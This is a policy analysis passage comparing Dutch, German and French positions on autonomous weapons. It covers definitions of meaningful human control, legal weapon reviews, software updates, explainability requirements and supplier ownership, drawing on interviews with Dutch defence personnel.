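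By 2021 the same two bodies were using a definition close to the standard one, in which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of Schipper's interviewees defined the term similarly, so when they talk about autonomous weapons, they include supervised ones that the 2015 definition left out.

### The 2021 advice and the ministers' answer

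The wider definition covers weapons the Dutch forces already own, so a ban on everything it includes was unlikely. In their 2021 advice, the two bodies wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons but allow partially autonomous ones under meaningful human control. They thought the Netherlands needed partially autonomous weapons, for example against hypersonic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react.

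Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), then the foreign and defence ministers, answered the advice's ten recommendations one by one in a letter to parliament that June, and called their answer the new basis for Dutch policy. They accepted in full the recommendation to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons. This was a real change, because by their own account the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify existing law but weren't willing to embrace a ban.

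The ministers wanted the ban to exempt existing systems such as the Goalkeeper and the Patriot but still be broad enough to have a practical effect. They also wanted every state that develops autonomous weapons to join. They insisted that the Dutch forces must be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use, even if using such weapons would be illegal. An army has to understand a weapon to defend against it, although much of what it learns would also help it to build one.

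The ministers argue that human judgement must remain part of using the weapon, because the law of armed conflict places the duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality on whoever plans, authorises or carries out an attack. They see human control as the way to ensure this. They approved the advisers' list of things to control as a basis for regulation. The list includes the type of target, the duration, the area and the circumstances.

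Most of this is consistent with what Schipper's interviewees said. A former officer in the drone industry described the same limits on target, time and area. The ministers' examples, a missile over the open sea and a chaotic fight in a crowded town, also fit the legal policymaker's rule that limits should tighten as autonomy and complexity increase.

Schipper's eleven interviewees included two ministry policymakers and two legal advisers, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Where these four repeat the letter, they may simply be restating the ministry's own position. The commanders who described respect for the law as part of being a soldier are better evidence that the principles have spread to the army, although they too work on introducing the technology.

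Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted that human rights law governs deadly force outside armed conflict and restricts it more tightly than the law of war does. This could soon matter, because in its 2026 white paper the ministry also prepares for sabotage in the "grey zone" between peace and war, according to Welingelichte Kringen. The wartime rule that soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight wouldn't apply to a robot guarding a Dutch base against saboteurs. Schipper's published interviews are about war and don't cover this case.

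### A ban that depends on an undefined term

In July 2021 the Dutch government defined fully autonomous weapons as those not under meaningful human control. A year later Hoekstra and Ollongren declined to endorse any specific definition of meaningful human control. The Netherlands therefore wants to ban fully autonomous weapons without having defined the control they lack. British campaigners found the same problem in their own government's formula.

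The ministers reasoned that the control a weapon needs differs from one situation to another, so a fixed definition wouldn't do justice to the debate. That is a good reason not to write a maximum flight time into a treaty, but a government can still set a minimum standard, such as requiring that every mission have a time limit or that the commander know what the weapon can mistake for a tank.

The ministers listed the factors that matter but did not say when limits set in advance become too loose. Without such a minimum, the interviewee who demanded a human in the loop and the former officer who would rely on preset limits could both claim to be following Dutch policy.

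According to Schipper, the prevailing view in the interviews and policy documents is that people must be able to understand and direct a machine's decisions and, where necessary, override them. If the interviewees hold that view, they are stricter than the ministers, who asked for human judgement in the use of a weapon but did not require that anyone be able to override it after launch. But some interviewees would let a drone work beyond radio contact, where nobody could override it, so the sample is probably more divided than Schipper's summary implies.

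### What a weapon review would have to establish

Before Dutch troops receive a new weapon, a defence ministry committee, the AIRCW, checks whether it complies with international law. The defence minister then decides, on the committee's advice, whether the forces may use it. Schipper's interviewees added that the ministry's materiel organisation is responsible for testing the software, and that defence lawyers make the final decision on legal questions.

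The procedure is clear, but a legal expert told Schipper it was "still an open question" which parts of an autonomous weapon's software the ministry must be able to inspect. A supplier may regard that software as a trade secret, and even with full access, the lawyers might not be able to tell why a neural network mistakes one vehicle for another.

Another expert said that a weapon is lawful only if someone can prove that it distinguishes military targets from civilians. Developers would prove this by testing the software on a set of images, but the expert was still asking which images should count as proof.

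This is harder because the army has not settled the conditions of use. The lawyers need to know where commanders would use the weapon before they can choose suitable test images, but commanders can't responsibly say until they have seen how it performs. The ministry could start with a narrow permission, such as attacks on tanks on open ground in daylight, and extend it as test results justify.

Software updates would add to the reviewers' work. One interviewee warned that a weapon could sit unused after an update "because only one or two people can do a review". As an invented example, if the forces used ten types of drone and each got a new version every month, there would be 120 updates a year. Two reviewers who each needed three weeks per update could check about 34 of them.

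The same interviewee would require a full review only if an update significantly changed the weapon's functioning or effect. But someone has to find out whether it did, and a small change to recognition software can have effects that nobody notices until they test it again.

Dutch policy on reviewing weapons after software updates is looser than personnel think it should be. Hoekstra and Ollongren don't mention updates in their answer on weapon reviews. The pressure to update quickly is also growing. Welingelichte Kringen reports that in its 2026 white paper, the ministry wants industry to be ready to counter the enemy's latest methods very quickly. A legal review lasting three weeks could delay an update that a frontline unit needs.

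Outsiders can't easily check how the committee deals with these problems. It publishes its advice online but leaves out commercially confidential and operationally sensitive material. The advisory bodies had wanted the government to push for a requirement that all states disclose their review results. The ministers refused, citing state security and commercial confidentiality.

### The promise of explainable software

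Dutch policy includes one requirement that current technology cannot meet. The advisory bodies recommended that partially autonomous weapons use explainable artificial intelligence, and the ministers agreed. The ministers took this to mean that the mathematical models and the data behind them must be "traceable and explainable at all times".

Schipper's interviewees wanted to use neural networks to recognise vehicles, although nobody can fully explain how such a network produces its results. The ministers' rule, applied literally, would exclude the software Dutch developers were working on.

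One interviewee said the ministry would not buy a system whose makers couldn't clearly demonstrate "explainability or traceability". The "or" may have been an accident of speech, but taken literally, it means a system could meet the condition by being traceable without being explainable. For example, a good log can make a drone's attack traceable even if nobody can explain how the network identified the target.

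If the ministry accepts traceability alone, it should say so, because it promised parliament more than that. If it insists on both, it may have to do without most drones that recognise targets on their own. Some soldiers in Schipper's sample might welcome that, but it would be hard to reconcile with some interviewees' fear of being slaughtered by an enemy that has such drones.

### Who owns the software

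Some personnel also want more control over suppliers than the ministers asked for. Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that commercial software must meet the defence organisation's guidelines and that auditors must be able to test algorithms against standards. They also warned against depending completely on another country, even an ally, for important technology.

One of Schipper's interviewees thought that buying target recognition from industry would amount to "outsourcing warfare", and wanted the forces to keep control of the algorithms. Another wanted the ministry to own both the data and the algorithms. A third would settle for an authority within the ministry that could check a system before anyone bought it. The third view is closest to the ministers' position.

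If the armed forces owned a weapon's software, lawyers could inspect the code and engineers could retest it after each change, which would help with several of the problems in weapon reviews. But the Dutch forces are poorly placed to insist on ownership. An interviewee said that they had always chosen to develop as little as possible themselves and had followed the market, the Americans and the Germans. In addition, a single purchasing agency, COMMIT, handles all agreements with manufacturers, so the people who will use a weapon don't negotiate over it.

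In 2022 the ministers acknowledged that staff at all levels needed training, and mentioned a masterclass for senior officials and a general data course. Such a course won't teach anyone to find an error in a recognition network. One interviewee wanted "soldiers who can program", and others confirmed that such people are rare.

### Guidance still on its way

In June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the defence organisation was already developing frameworks and guidelines for the design and use of algorithms. In the spring of 2025 one of Schipper's interviewees was still waiting for a policy document that people who work with autonomous weapons could consult. The document would set out the principles and the legal and ethical requirements a system must meet.

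A legal officer described some recent progress, saying that standards for data sets, reliability and explainability didn't exist yet, "or only because we've recently developed it". But the Dutch government told parliament in the 2025–2026 session that it was still investigating how the armed forces could verify and validate military AI.

The interviewees' account of unfinished rules is probably right, because some of them are responsible for writing those rules, though eleven people might not know about every document in a large ministry. It is understandable that an army that didn't regularly use such weapons hadn't finished its instructions for them, but this excuse will weaken as the forces rely more on unmanned weapons.

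Until the guidance exists, a commander has the law of armed conflict and the ministers' general criteria to go on. Those may be enough to reject an obviously reckless mission, but they are much less help in deciding whether a recognition score of 97 per cent is good enough on a particular road.

The question of blame is also unsettled. The advisory bodies suggested that the government consider strict state responsibility, which would make a state responsible for unlawful harm caused by its autonomous weapons even if nobody proved fault. The ministers replied that existing law contains no such rule for these weapons, but promised to explore the options. Such a rule might make it easier for victims to get compensation, but it wouldn't satisfy the interviewee who wanted retribution.

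### The Dutch position since 2022

The Netherlands chaired the UN expert group from 2024 to 2026, aiming for consensus on elements of future agreements. This may be why it did not join the 42 states that called for urgent action in September 2025, since a chair who takes sides finds it harder to broker a compromise. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that Dutch support for regulation had weakened.

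The ministers had proposed a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2022. They preferred that forum to a separate treaty because the major military powers take part in it, and they doubted that a treaty without those powers would be effective. However, any one of the powers can block an agreement in that forum.

The Dutch ministers' approach has not yet succeeded, but it still may. Under the two-year mandate that states agreed in November 2026, the expert group can recommend that the new instrument become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

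In September 2026 the Dutch parliament's defence committee asked how ministers deal with the risks of developing, buying and using unmanned systems, including risks to safety. The government responded with *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 15 October.

### General Leinhos and the German position

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, then head of the German armed forces' Cyber and Information Space Command, said that Germany had "a very clear position" and "no intention of procuring ... autonomous systems". MIT Technology Review reported the remark, citing Reuters.

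Leinhos was a serving officer stating an official position, so his remark doesn't reveal what he thought personally, let alone what German soldiers thought. It is also narrower than it sounds, because the German forces already had Patriot batteries, which can engage missiles automatically and count as autonomous under the standard definition. Unless he overlooked them, he must have meant weapons more autonomous than these.

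MIT Technology Review also reported, citing Politico, that many soldiers may support the use of autonomous weapons but that others shared Leinhos's views. It based this on a remark by Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who saw a "rift running through essentially every military". Dickow is a civilian researcher, and the article cites no survey or interviews to support the claim.

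He may well have been right about a rift in the German forces in 2018, as Dutch and Estonian interviewees have since disagreed among themselves. But none of the main studies of European personnel included German soldiers, so this evidence can't confirm the rift or show how many soldiers were on each side.

Later German policy resembles the Dutch approach. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control and promised to work towards outlawing them internationally. In 2022 Germany, France, the Netherlands and four other European states jointly proposed to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Germany also joined the call for urgent action in September 2025.

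These promises rule out only weapons that are completely beyond human control. A drone that attacks on its own within limits set by a commander is not completely beyond human control, so Germany could have bought one without breaking its word. The 2021 coalition agreement also committed only the parties that signed it, and they no longer govern together. So neither Leinhos's remark nor the 2021 pledge reliably shows what Germany is willing to buy in 2026.

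Hoekstra and Ollongren explain that the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research in the European Union, doesn't finance lethal autonomous weapons that leave no scope for meaningful human control over attacks on people. This rule applies to Dutch, German and French companies alike, but it doesn't stop any of the three governments from paying for such a weapon itself.

### The French distinction

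In an opinion from April 2021, the defence ethics committee that advises the French armed forces minister distinguished fully autonomous weapons from other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, and rejected the fully autonomous ones. Such a weapon could change its own operating rules, including its rules for attacking, beyond the framework people had given it, and could act without military command assessing the situation.

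It was willing to accept partly autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A commander can assign such a weapon to identify, classify and attack targets within a set framework. The weapon may then carry out every step of an attack by itself, as long as it doesn't rewrite its instructions.

The French limit is therefore very different from the 2015 Dutch definition, as four examples show. The answers for each weapon follow from the wording of the definitions and are not official classifications.

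| Weapon | Autonomous under the standard definition? | Autonomous under the Dutch definition of 2015? | Fully autonomous under the French distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that its crew can switch off | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Drone that hunts for vehicles while an operator can stop its attacks | Yes | No | No |
| The same drone, knowingly sent beyond radio contact | Yes | Yes | No |
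| Weapon that changes its own rules of attack without a commander's assessment | Yes | No, if read literally | Yes |

The third row matters most for soldiers. A drone that nobody can stop is the typical autonomous weapon under the old Dutch definition, but France's ban wouldn't cover it as long as it follows its instructions. The French position is close to Finland's, since both would ban weapons that set their own objectives or change their mission without human approval.

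Few soldiers would object to banning the weapon in the last row. One of Schipper's interviewees doubted that anyone would ever accept a weapon that keeps learning while in use, and Dutch officers who favour autonomy still want a person to decide how much autonomy the weapon has. A drone that follows its instructions perfectly could still make the mistakes that worried them, such as taking a school bus for a tank. The conditions on partly autonomous weapons are much more important than the ban for preventing those mistakes.

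France has kept to a two-part approach in its diplomacy. It backed the joint European proposal of 2022 and the call for urgent action in 2025, both of which fit the committee's distinction. That doesn't prove the armed forces ministry still uses the committee's exact definitions when it buys weapons. The main studies also contain no evidence of whether French officers know the distinction, agree with it or could apply it to a real drone.

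| Country | National rule | Legal position | Evidence from personnel | Degree of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ban on fully autonomous weapons; partially autonomous ones allowed with human control that depends on the situation | Existing law applies but needs further specification, for example in a protocol | Schipper's 11 interviews (2025); Verdiesen's experiment with 239 defence staff (2017) | Close on legal principles; guidance unfinished; some personnel want stricter control of updates and suppliers |
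| Germany | 2021 coalition pledge against weapons completely beyond human control; current procurement rule: gap | Backed two-part regulation in 2022 and urgent action in 2025 | Gap: only an official statement by Leinhos and a researcher's opinion (both 2018) | Gap |
| France | 2021 ethics committee opinion rejecting fully autonomous weapons and accepting partly autonomous ones under conditions; current procurement rule: gap | Backed two-part regulation in 2022 and urgent action in 2025 | Gap | Gap |
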